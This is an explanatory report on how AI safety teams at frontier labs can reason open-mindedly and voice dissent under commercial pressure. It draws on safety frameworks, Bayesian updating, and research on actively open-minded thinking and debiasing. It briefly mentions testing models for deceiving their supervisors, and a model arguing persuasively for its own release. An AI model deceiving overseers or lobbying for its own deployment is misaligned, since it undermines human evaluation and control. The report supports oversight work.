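# Open-minded reasoning and dissent in AI safety teams under commercial pressure

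## What are open-minded reasoning and dissent in an AI safety team, and why do they need rules?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large AI models and sell access to them. At these companies, an AI safety team is a group of employees who judge whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release. Open-minded reasoning in such a team means that members look for reasons against the answer they favour, weigh those reasons fairly, and are only as confident as the search justifies. Psychologists call this actively open-minded thinking. Dissent means telling colleagues or superiors that you disagree with their judgement or with a decision they are about to make.

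Open-minded reasoning and dissent are hard in a safety team because the company that pays for the team's judgements also earns money by releasing models quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its published rules for managing catastrophic risk, acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that meeting higher security standards in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In a lawsuit that November, California's attorney general alleged that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that claim.

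### What a safety team does, and when its judgement counts

Safety staff test models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software or helping a novice make a biological weapon. They also test for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who supervise the model. They design safeguards, write up their findings and advise on whether to go ahead. OpenAI (2025) said it divided this work among several groups. A preparedness team identified and forecast dangerous capabilities, research teams worked on making models reliable and obedient to human intent, and platform safety teams wrote usage policies, monitored models after release and passed what they learned back to the others.

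A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff first run "early warning evaluations", tests that target particular threats, and compare the results with an alert threshold that Google sets slightly below the capability level it considers critical. If a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If it is at the critical level, they also estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that this risk is acceptable. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it argues how large the risks from its models are and whether they are acceptable.

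The team's judgement can change a decision well before the public hears of a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation even to continue a frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of that kind in August 2026 while it strengthened safeguards.

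The tests do not settle the matter by themselves at any of these points. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, finds no stable scientific consensus in the field. Two competent evaluators can therefore disagree about the same results, and an executive has no agreed standard for checking who is right.

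People other than the evaluators make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, approve the risk report and any plans that depend on it. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the possible recommendations, which range from approval to a request for more testing or stronger protection. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a Launch Review forum approves model releases (Google, 2026). A reporting line usually connects the person who ran the test to the person who decides, through the managers who set her tasks, pay and promotion.

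### Two different failures

An evaluator's view helps a decision only if she has reasoned well and the view reaches the people who decide, and either condition can fail even when the other is met.

Suppose an evaluator estimates on Monday that a new model has a 5% chance of having reached the critical level for hacking. On Thursday she sees a test result that she judges eight times as likely from a model at that level as from a model below it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, her odds should move from 1:19 to 8:19, or about 30%. In the first failure, she finds a reason to discount the test or doesn't examine it closely, so she still believes 5% and honestly reports it. In the second failure, she revises her estimate to 30% but keeps it to herself, and the report still gives 5%.

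An executive reading the report cannot tell the two cases apart, but they need different solutions. Researchers who study organisations use "voice" to mean telling people with the power to act about a problem, doubt or suggestion at work, and "silence" to mean knowingly withholding one. The evaluator who is stuck at 5% is not silent in this sense because she has nothing to withhold, so an anonymous hotline would not help her. Training her to look for evidence against her own view might help. The same training would do little for a colleague who has already reached 30% and fears what her manager will think, because it would make her estimate more accurate without making her more willing to share it.

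This also makes it hard to judge a company by how much dissent its channels collect. An empty channel might mean that staff agree for good reasons, that nobody has reconsidered their views, or that nobody dares to write. A busy one might be full of people who haven't revised the views they formed two years ago. Recording dissent may even hinder open-minded reasoning, because someone who has put an objection on record now has a position to defend, and may find it harder to give up when the next test finds no problem.

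Either failure can also work against release. A safety researcher can keep believing that a model is dangerous after good evidence that it is not, and a member of an anxious team can think the alarm is overblown but not say so. Commercial pressure makes errors that favour release the more obvious worry, but the same standard of reasoning applies whether someone is arguing for release or against it.

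### An odd result five days before release

In this invented example, a company plans to release a model on Tuesday. Its hacking test has twenty tasks, and the alert threshold is eight solved tasks. The model solved three in the official run. On the Thursday before release, the evaluator reruns the test with better software tools and a longer time limit, and the model solves nine.

The gap could be due to chance. If the new set-up gave the model no real advantage and the forty attempts were independent, a gap at least this wide in this direction would appear about 4 times in 100. The result deserves attention but isn't conclusive.

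The team could first lose the finding by explaining it away. Perhaps solutions to the tasks leaked into the training data, the scoring script has a bug, or no real attacker would have so much time. Any of these may be true, but it would be a mistake to accept the first explanation that keeps the launch on Tuesday, especially when nobody looked for bugs in the run that produced the convenient score of three. In a good process, the team scrutinizes both runs equally. It writes down each rival explanation with a check that could refute it, such as testing the model on new tasks to check for a leak or reading its logs to check for a scoring bug. It also decides beforehand what to do if the checks will take more than five days. OpenAI's default would help here. The company treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as over a threshold when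 it could not rule that out. Google's framework is more flexible, since staff may adjust the alert threshold if they judge the risks acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. That is sensible when the threshold was badly set, but five days before a launch, someone with no stake in the date should make the adjustment.

Suppose the evaluator does take the result seriously and reaches 30%. She still says nothing at Friday's review meeting, because the result is preliminary, her colleagues have worked towards Tuesday for months, and somebody senior probably knows already. The process should not depend on her courage at that moment. It would be better for the chair to ask every evaluator in writing, before the meeting, for a probability and any result they would like to see repeated. This would give her a way to report an unfinished finding. To hide her concern, she would have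 to write down a number she does not believe, which is harder than staying quiet in a meeting.

Now suppose she tells her manager, and he writes the summary for the leadership: "Extended runs showed some variance; follow-up is under way." This is true, but it leaves out the score of nine, the alert threshold and the 30%. He may be acting in good faith, since he hears many such worries and most come to nothing. A good process lets him add his own view but not replace hers. The leadership receives her note with his summary, and she sees the summary before he sends it. Anthropic's procedure for risk reports does some of this. Internal feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. However, Anthropic does not specify that the feedback must be passed on in its author's own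 words. The procedure is also for a report that comes out every few months, so a worry about a particular launch may need another route.

Finally, the leaders may read her note in full and release the model anyway. This is not necessarily a failure, because a 30% chance that a model has reached a capability level is not a 30% chance of disaster. The safeguards may hold even if she is right, or the first customers may be a small group that the company has vetted. But she should be able to expect a written answer from the decision-maker that explains why the release is going ahead, what evidence would reverse the decision, and who will look for that evidence and by when. OpenAI commits to part of this in its governance framework, which says that it documents why it finds the risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

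### Why good habits are not enough

Institutionalising a practice means setting it up so that it survives a change of manager and a tight deadline. A head of testing who asks people every Friday what worries them has an excellent habit, but the company has not institutionalised it if her successor does not continue it.

Managers in this industry change often. In August 2026, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies disbanding it. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI adds that the leaders in these areas all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The preparedness team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, had arrived in February and moved to other work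 about five months later. The previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July. If either man had personally promised to hear evaluators out, the promise would have lasted only until July. A requirement built into the release review would have been more likely to survive.

Deadlines are probably the harder test, because a practice can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. The team skips the written round of questions once for lack of time, then skips it again because the next launch is just as rushed. A rule helps if it specifies what happens when the step is missing, for instance that the launch waits. Companies do sometimes delay launches. OpenAI reports that it held back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It is unclear from the company's account whether disagreement among staff played any part.

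Written rules can change too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that general commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies might set the pace. It then revised the new version four times by July. The post of Responsible Scaling Officer, also created in the first version, remains. Because the commitment was written down, Anthropic had to change it openly, whereas a manager's Friday habit can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Under the current text, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, the board approves them in consultation with the Trust,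 and the company publishes a list of the changes.

### Disagreeing with a judgement and reporting a broken rule

In the invented case, the evaluator who thinks the leaders were wrong to release the model disagrees with a judgement, and nobody need have acted improperly. She would be reporting a violation if someone had skipped a further assessment that the company's framework required once the model reached the alert threshold, or had deleted the score of nine from the record. Whistleblowing, which means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger inside or outside the organisation, usually with some legal protection, overlaps with both. Most of its familiar procedures suit violations better, because an investigator can establish whether someone skipped a step but can't establish on Friday whether 30% was the right number.

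Anthropic's policy has separate procedures for the two.

| | Disagreement over a risk report | Report of a broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the person claims | The method is weak, the analysis has gaps or the evidence is thin | Someone may not have complied with the policy |
| Who receives it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and the Trust | A choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer |
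| What Anthropic promises | To ask for feedback and pass it on; it "may" use it to improve the report | Anonymity if wanted, a prompt investigation, a written record and protection from retaliation |

Someone who reports a violation gets much stronger promises than someone who disagrees with a decision. This is reasonable because an accusation puts both the accuser and the accused at risk. But if a company only has a process for reporting violations, it pushes an evaluator who merely disagrees to accuse somebody to get a hearing. A company can also make the opposite mistake and treat a skipped test as a difference of opinion.

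Some cases are borderline. Anthropic shares the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. Whether an omission matters to an outside researcher is a matter of judgement, but for the most capable models that judgement determines whether the policy requires an external review.

Changes to a framework can also move concerns from one category to the other. If a policy names the safeguards a model must have, releasing the model without them is a violation that any employee can point to. If the policy instead requires a convincing argument that the risks are acceptable, and the chief executive decides whether it is convincing, the company can make a very bad decision without breaking any rule. More concerns then count as disagreement, where the evaluator has fewer guarantees.

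## What is actively open-minded thinking, and what does it predict?

An evaluator who sees a strong test result and doesn't change her beliefs may have made any of several mistakes. In the 1980s, Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, developed an account of thinking that helps distinguish them. In his account, thinking begins when someone is unsure what to believe or do, and consists of search followed by inference. The thinker searches for possibilities (candidate answers), evidence that bears on them, and goals (the standards she will use to judge answers). She then uses the evidence to strengthen or weaken each possibility in light of those goals.

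In the invented hacking test, the model solved three tasks in the official run and nine with better tools and more time. The possibilities include a real ability to hack, leaked solutions and a bug in the scoring script. Logs and a fresh set of tasks would provide evidence. The goals are easier to overlook. The score of three is enough if the team only wants to know whether the model stayed below the threshold in the official run, but the score of nine matters more if the team wants to know what a patient attacker could do with the model.

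Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is Baron's name for thinking that avoids several errors. People may search too little and settle for the first answer that comes to mind. They may look mainly for evidence that supports what they already believe or want, or hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard than welcome evidence, which psychologists call myside bias. They can also end up more confident than their search justifies. *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking* (Baron and Streicher, 2021) describes AOT as a set of standards for how to think, so a person can meet them on one question and miss them on another.

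### How far should one test result move you?

The evaluator should have moved from 5% to about 30% because the result she saw was eight times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. A flag from a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones is such a result. Out of 1,000 models like hers, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 40 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so 40 of the 135 flagged models, or about 30%, would be dangerous. The flag multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 8, a number statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

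Now suppose a reader of the test report finds the flag unwelcome and treats the ratio as if it were 2. She moves from 5% to only about 10%. She can sincerely say she has changed her mind in response to the evidence, so the error is hard to spot. A colleague could ask what would have to be true for the ratio to be 2. The test would have to flag 40% of harmless models, and the team can look up the actual rate if it has run the test on models it knows to be harmless.

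Uneven weighing does more damage when the evidence is mixed. The test clears 90% of harmless models and 20% of dangerous ones, so a clean result should divide the odds of danger by 4.5. If one test flags the model and a second test, with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, clears it, the two results together should raise the probability of danger from 5% to about 9%. A reader who gives the clean result its full weight but only doubles the odds for the flag, instead of multiplying them by 8, will lower her estimate to about 2% when she should have raised it, even though she has read both results.

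The opposite error is just as easy to make. Someone who already fears a model may read "flags 80% of dangerous models" as an 80% chance that this model is dangerous, forgetting how rare dangerous models are.

### When to stop looking

By Baron's standard for AOT, how much to search depends on how important the question is and what further search is likely to turn up. AOT therefore doesn't require people to follow up every doubt before a launch, which would be impossible. Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, note that gathering information takes time and effort while each further piece tends to help less, so a good judge needs to recognise when to stop. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, add that someone who maximised reflection might never reach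 a decision, though they think most people reflect too little.

Suppose the evaluator's estimate is 30% after the first test flags the model, and she can run the second test. There is a 31% chance that the second test also flags the model, which would raise her estimate to 77%. Otherwise, her estimate would fall to 9%. If leadership would hold the model back at 77% and release it at 9%, the test is probably worth some delay. If they would hold it back either way, she can stop and write her report. Rerunning the first test on the same tasks would be less useful than running a new test, because a leaked solution or a scoring bug would probably cause the same mistake again.

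A team can also stop testing once it gets the result it wants. Suppose it accepts any clean result but reruns the test whenever the model is flagged, up to three runs in all. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of a clean result on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of getting one rises to 49%. Each rerun looks like extra care, so the team should fix the number of runs before it sees the first score.

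### Measuring a standard with a questionnaire

Researchers usually measure AOT by asking people how far they agree with statements about good thinking. Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the first widely used scale in 1997. Its items included "A person should always consider new possibilities" and "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Agreeing with the second lowers the score. By 2007 the scale had grown to 41 items, some of them from older measures of dogmatism and openness. Stanovich and Toplak now recommend a 13-item version with six possible answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and no neutral option. They put its reliability at .84, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers across the items.

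Stanovich and Toplak rewrote several items because the word "belief" was causing a problem. Scores on some short scales had correlated with religiosity at about −.6 or stronger (correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation). They came to suspect that when people read that they should revise their beliefs, religious people think of God, while secular people think of something like which supermarket has the better deli counter. The secular respondent then gets a high score for being willing to give up an opinion she hardly cares about. Stanovich and Toplak admit that their own secular outlook may have kept them from noticing the problem.

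In 2020, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues published an eight-item scale measuring how far people agree that beliefs and opinions should change according to evidence. High scorers were less likely to believe in conspiracies and the paranormal, and more likely to accept a variety of scientific claims. Stanovich and Toplak report that the correlation with religious belief shrank from −.42 to −.20 when the researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion".

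New wording does not remove the problem for a safety team. An applicant might be thinking of her favourite programming tools when she agrees that people should revise their opinions, and never consider her view of whether the next model could cause a catastrophe. Baron and Streicher's description of the questionnaires fits this worry. They treat a high score as a sign that someone endorses the standards, and a person can endorse standards without following them.

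Even so, AOT scores predict performance on tests of rational thinking. Stanovich, West and Toplak built 20 of these tests, on topics like probability and overconfidence. Scores on their 30-item AOT scale correlated with performance on all 20, and predicted performance on 17 of them even after controlling for cognitive ability.

### What do high scorers do differently?

Haran and colleagues asked whether people who score high on actively open-minded thinking look for more information, and whether that makes them more accurate. They ran three online studies with Americans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid each participant 50 cents.

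In one study, 183 people saw a few dozen objects of different types on a screen for four seconds and could look again as often as they liked. They then judged which type was the most common and gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the total number of objects. The ranges contained the right number only 52% of the time, so people were too confident. People who scored one point higher on the seven-point scale of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) took about 22% more looks on average. Over four rounds, they also got 0.2 more choices and 0.45 more ranges right. AOT accounted for about 6% of the variation in looking, 3% in correct choices and 8% in correct ranges. Grit and the enjoyment of hard thinking did not predict accuracy.

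Haran and colleagues then fixed the number of looks at two, five or eight for another 220 people, and AOT no longer predicted accuracy. High scorers in the earlier study had apparently done better because they gathered more information. But participants had no prior opinion about the coloured balls to defend, so the experiment could not show whether high scorers weigh unwelcome evidence fairly, which is what a safety team most needs to know.

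In the third study, 200 people predicted ten American football games from a past season and could look up as many as ten facts about each. In the six games that the team with the better record won, people with higher AOT scores had looked up more facts, predicted more accurately and were less overconfident. In the four upsets, people who had looked up more facts did much worse (r = −.50), and high AOT scorers did slightly worse, though that could be chance. Forecasters can't know in advance which games will be upsets, but records are usually a fair guide, so looking up more facts should help on average. An evaluator should still worry about the exceptions, because if every available result comes from a test set-up that makes the model look weaker than it is, reading more results will make her more confident but not more accurate.

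The study measured open-mindedness but did not assign it, so something else could explain both the high scores and the extra looks, such as how seriously people took a 50-cent survey. Agreeing with four of the seven AOT items lowers the score, so people who tick boxes carelessly would tend to miss the highest scores, and they would probably not look at the screen many times either.

### A small correlation in a forecasting tournament

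*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied people who are probably more like AI safety staff. A research agency of the US intelligence community ran a tournament in which volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as North Korea testing a nuclear device by a given date. The analysis covers 199 questions and 743 people who took part for two years. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training.

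The tournament scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives 75% to an event that occurs gets (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125, and a perfect forecast gets 0. Mellers and colleagues adjusted the scores for question difficulty and correlated them with a range of measures. Negative correlations in the table mean that people who scored higher on the measure made smaller errors.

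| Measure | Correlation with forecasting error |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question (belief updating) | −.49 |
| Working in a team | −.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −.30 |
| Pattern-recognition test (Raven's matrices) | −.23 |
| Political knowledge, first and second year | −.18 and −.20 |
| Training in probability | −.17 |
| AOT score | −.10 |

A correlation of −.10 means that AOT accounts for 1% of the variation in accuracy. When Mellers and colleagues controlled for intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork in a regression, AOT no longer significantly predicted accuracy. In a larger model of how all the successful predictors relate to each other, AOT still had a small direct link to accuracy (−.07).

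Measurement may partly explain why the correlation is weak. The seven-item scale had a reliability of only .65, but correcting for that would strengthen the correlation only to about −.13. The forecasters also averaged 5.9 out of 7 and none scored below 4, which left high scorers little room to differ from the rest. Applicants to a safety team would probably also score near the top, which is a reason to expect an equally weak correlation among them.

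The AOT score also had almost no relation to how often people updated their forecasts (r = .05), even though high scorers agree that people should revise their opinions. The number of updates is a crude measure because it includes bad revisions, and people who return to a question later have seen more news. When the researchers used only first forecasts, the accuracy advantage of frequent updaters disappeared. Still, people's behavior while forecasting predicted their accuracy much better than their AOT scores did.

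### Is AOT just a political outlook?

Liberals tend to score higher on AOT scales than conservatives, so the scales might partly measure politics. In *Trust and Contested Beliefs* (2025), Stanovich and Toplak reported preliminary results on this question from about 680 people. Scores on the 13-item AOT scale correlated .36 with liberal ideology. Liberals scored higher on left-wing authoritarianism, but AOT correlated negatively with both left-wing (−.20) and right-wing (−.47) authoritarianism. The researchers also chose nine contested claims that would appeal to liberals, such as the claim that Donald Trump's campaign staged the attempt on his life in July 2024. Belief in all nine rose with liberalism, but none had a significant positive correlation with AOT, and five had a significant negative one.

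These results make it unlikely that the scale merely measures liberalism. They don't show that high scorers resist claims that appeal to them personally, because the same correlations could appear even if high-scoring liberals and conservatives disagreed as much as low-scoring ones.

The study also compared belief in true and false conspiracies. Of all its measures, AOT had the strongest positive correlation with telling the two apart (.36). This was almost entirely because high scorers were less likely to believe false conspiracies (−.38), since they were hardly more likely to believe true ones (.04). A safety team has to dismiss false alarms and also accept a true one while the evidence is incomplete. If the pattern carried over from conspiracies to test results, which nobody has shown, a high AOT score would be a better sign that someone can dismiss false alarms than that they can accept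 true ones.

### The bias that the scales fail to predict

Baron designed the standard of AOT largely to counter myside bias, but people with high AOT scores do not seem to show less of it. Stanovich and Toplak call this finding "very troubling", and much of the evidence comes from their own research group. In one of their studies, people gave more arguments for their own side than against it, and the gap was unrelated to their AOT scores. Another compared two measures of thinking style with two measures of bias, one in producing arguments and one in evaluating evidence, and none of the four correlations was significant.

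Other researchers reached similar results. Dan Kahan and Jonathan Corbin even found in 2016 that liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores. Baron criticised that study. Stanovich and Toplak reply that most of the problems he raised would push the relationship towards zero rather than reverse it. A later study by Neil Stenhouse and colleagues found no relationship between AOT scores and the size of that disagreement.

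Stanovich and Toplak explain the paradox by the kind of belief involved. In the argument "All living things need water; roses need water; therefore roses are living things," the conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. People who accept the argument let their knowledge of roses override the logic. High AOT scorers are better at avoiding this mistake, and Stanovich and Toplak think the scales measure a tendency to step back from one's first response. Myside bias usually concerns convictions, which are beliefs that people hold with emotional commitment and often tie to their values. Stepping back from a conviction may be far harder, or people may never notice that there is anything to step back from. Stanovich and Toplak also report that someone who shows strong myside bias on one issue does not tend to show it on others. Some beliefs reliably provoke more of it than others,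 so the bias may depend more on the belief than on the person.

Baron thinks the questionnaire measures which standards people endorse. As Stanovich and Toplak quote him, people may accept the standards and mostly follow them, but "have gaps when they are strongly committed to a particular view". Both sides therefore expect the score to be a poor guide on questions that people care deeply about, but they disagree about what has failed. Baron thinks the person already accepts the standard but has not applied it, so colleagues can appeal to it. Stanovich and Toplak put less hope in individual effort and more in institutions whose rules let people benefit from good reasoning they have not mastered.

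A safety team deals with both kinds of belief. Someone can check whether a scoring script has a bug, and few people build their identity on the answer. The belief that the world is safer if this company stays ahead of its rivals is much closer to a conviction, and so is the belief that the whole industry is reckless. On either account, an evaluator with a high AOT score may be excellent at finding the bug but no better than anyone else at questioning her convictions. Those convictions can also influence how hard she looks for the bug.

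However, discounting a surprising result is sometimes rational. Stanovich and Toplak cite work that defends using prior knowledge to judge new evidence. If the evaluator isn't sure that her test flags only 10% of harmless models, a flag on a model she has good reason to think harmless is some evidence that the false alarm rate is higher, so she should move to less than 30%. But she needs to have doubted the test before she saw the result, and to apply the same doubt to a model she distrusts.

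### Should a safety team hire by AOT score?

Screening applicants with an AOT questionnaire probably wouldn't help a safety team much. If the tournament correlation of .10 held among applicants and both measures followed a bell curve, 53% of those in the top half on AOT would also be in the top half for accuracy, compared with 50% if names were picked at random. Even this small gain depends on honest answers. Forecasters in the tournament weren't answering the questionnaire to get a job, whereas an applicant can easily guess that a safety team wants her to disagree that changing your mind is a sign of weakness. The scale would also tend to screen out religious applicants, since Stanovich and Toplak still expect a correlation of −.20 to −.30 with religiosity when the wording is fair.

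Watching people make judgements looks more promising. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted about 15 on average. The best group remained clearly more accurate than the worst for the rest of the two years. A company could score applicants on a set of short forecasts, although how well they predict elections may be only weakly related to how well they judge a model.

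To study myside bias, Stanovich and Toplak recommend giving a person evidence against a belief she holds on a contested matter and seeing how she responds. An interviewer could give an applicant a mock safety report on a question where she has a firm view, ask for a probability, and then add a test result with known error rates. An applicant who starts at 5% and sees the flag from the earlier example should end near 30%. If she then sees a clean result from an independent test, she should come down to about 9%. The interviewer should try both alarming and reassuring results, because an applicant who updates readily in one direction may resist updating in the other. Nobody appears to have validated such an exercise for AI safety staff. Because myside bias on one issue is such a poor predictor of bias on another, a good performance would be weak evidence about how the same person will treat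 a result that threatens her own project two years later.

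## Can an organisation make its people more open-minded?

A company that cannot reliably hire open-minded people can still try to improve how its current staff reason. It can train them, change whom they have to justify their judgements to, or score their forecasts against what happens. Each method has worked in some experiments, but most participants were students or volunteers whose jobs did not depend on their answers. Nobody appears to have tested any of the methods on an AI safety team.

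### "What if the result had gone the other way?"

The easiest method is to have people ask themselves one question. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had people with firm views on capital punishment read new studies about it. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. The question reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. A second experiment, on how people test a first impression of someone's personality, showed the same pattern. The two experiments had 150 participants.

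An appeal to fairness probably does little because most people think they are already being fair, whereas the question gives them something specific to check. In the invented hacking test, the evaluator could ask herself where she would look for bugs if the official run had scored nine and the rerun three. The experiments didn't show whether people keep asking the question once nobody prompts them, so a team would do better to print it on every review form than to teach it once.

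### A computer game about bias

The agency that ran the forecasting tournament also paid for a more ambitious attempt to reduce bias. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people to watch a 30-minute video about three biases or play a computer game about the same biases for about an hour. Players searched for a missing neighbour and faced decisions designed to expose their biases. After each level, they got feedback on their mistakes and practised avoiding them.

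One of the three was confirmation bias, which overlaps heavily with myside bias. The game reduced it by 1.09 standard deviations immediately and 0.58 eight weeks later. The video reduced it by 0.38 and 0.26 at the same points. Players also improved on types of confirmation-bias problems that the game had not taught.

The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. Immediately after the training, those who watched the video recognised the biases better than those who played the game (69 points out of 100 against 59), even though they had reduced their own biases less. A company that checks its training with a quiz on the names of biases could therefore easily pick the course that reduces bias less.

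*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the game helps when nobody mentions bias. Its business case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. In the case, each student ran a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race in cold weather despite a history of engine failures. The payoffs favoured racing, and a graph of past failures by temperature looked inconclusive. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of races without failures, could see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

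The students, at a French business school, got the case in an ordinary class, with no hint that it was connected to the game. Of the 108 who had not yet played, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 who had. Sellier and colleagues' *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally reported this as a 29% reduction, but its percentages work out at 19%, the figure now in the journal's abstract.

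This is probably the closest any training study has come to a launch decision, but it has several weaknesses. Students chose their own training dates, so the trained group may have differed from the start. They scored higher on a test of reflective thinking, although the effect remained after controlling for this. The effect also appeared among the 50 students who trained within a day of the case, where 50% of those who trained before it chose to race, compared with 86% of those who trained after it. It is less certain that the effect lasts. Of the 57 students who had trained more than six weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, and with so few people the difference from the untrained group could easily be chance.

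Also, the case's only right answer was to withdraw, so a student who had just become more cautious would have looked less biased. The trained students were less confident, though this did not explain their choices. They wrote fewer arguments for racing than the untrained students (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more arguments against it. A second case in which racing was the right choice would have shown whether they were reasoning better. Even if all of the effect was real, it was too small to stop most of the trained students from choosing to race.

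### An hour of probability training

The best evidence that the effects of training last comes from the Good Judgment Project, the university team that won the forecasting tournament in which AOT scores had predicted little. The project randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training. The training took no more than an hour and covered base rates (how often similar events have happened before), how far to move a probability on new evidence, and common biases. Trained forecasters had 10–12% better Brier scores than untrained ones in the first two years and 6–7% better in the next two. They were still ahead at the end of each nine-month season.

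Mellers and her co-authors report that the training improved both calibration and resolution, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues list training as one of five reasons for the team's success, along with finding talented forecasters and putting them in teams. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the analysis left out people who attempted 30 questions or fewer, and training could have affected who dropped out.

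Forecasters were more accurate when they said they had used a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past cases. An evaluator on a safety team could do the same when a rerun scores much higher than the official run, by asking how often that has happened with earlier models and why. She would need a record of those cases, which the company must have started keeping years earlier.

The tournament shows that a short course can improve judgement for months when people have little at stake in the answer. The forecasters were asked questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date, and their managers had no preferred answer and hadn't promised one to customers. The tournament therefore doesn't show that the course would protect the judgement of an evaluator whose colleagues are waiting to launch.

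### Staying open-minded in an argument

*Open-mindedness* (Dolbier, Dieffenbach and Lieberman, 2024), a *Psychological Review* survey of interventions, suggests why training might fail at that point. It proposes that changing how people think, or what motivates them, can make them open-minded at first. Once somebody challenges their beliefs, they may also need to manage their emotions and handle the conversation well. A course on base rates would address how an evaluator thinks, but the evaluator may also need practice at answering an irritated product manager without giving in or becoming stubborn.

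This is a proposal for combining methods, and nobody has shown that the combination works in a company. The survey grew out of concern about hostility between political parties. An earlier version was a chapter of Dieffenbach's *Neural Representations of Attitude Polarization and Open-Mindedness* (2021), which calls it a narrative review, so it describes and organises studies instead of pooling their results into an average effect.

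Some researchers have tried a much shorter intervention, a message that warns readers about the pitfalls of closed-minded thinking, which PsyPost covered in *a simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation*. *How to Train Yourself to Be More Open-Minded*, which appears to summarise the same research, describes two experiments in which a warning about five such pitfalls raised AOT scores and helped people tell facts from falsehoods. The improvement in telling facts from falsehoods matters more, because people can endorse a standard they have just read about without following it.

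A project funded by the Templeton Foundation uses AI systems to argue with people about topics on which people often hold inaccurate beliefs. The AI presents strong evidence against participants' views, and the researchers observe whether they change their minds. The researchers also want to know whether participants become more open-minded afterwards. This is a separate question because a persuasive opponent can change someone's mind without improving how she thinks. The foundation's description covers the plan but gives no results.

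If a safety team used an AI to argue the opposing side, nobody would have to risk a friendship or a promotion by doing it. But the AI may be the model being evaluated, or a closely related one, and a model's skill at arguing for its own release is little evidence that it is safe. The team would have to check the AI's factual claims and make it argue against release as often as for it.

### Whom does the analyst have to convince?

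A company can also leave its analysts' habits alone and change whom they answer to. Psychologists use "accountability" for the expectation that one will have to justify a judgement to somebody. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse. It tends to make people more self-critical under three conditions:

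- they do not know what their audience thinks,
- the audience will judge how they reasoned and not which answer they reached, and
- they learn that they will have to explain themselves before they form a view.

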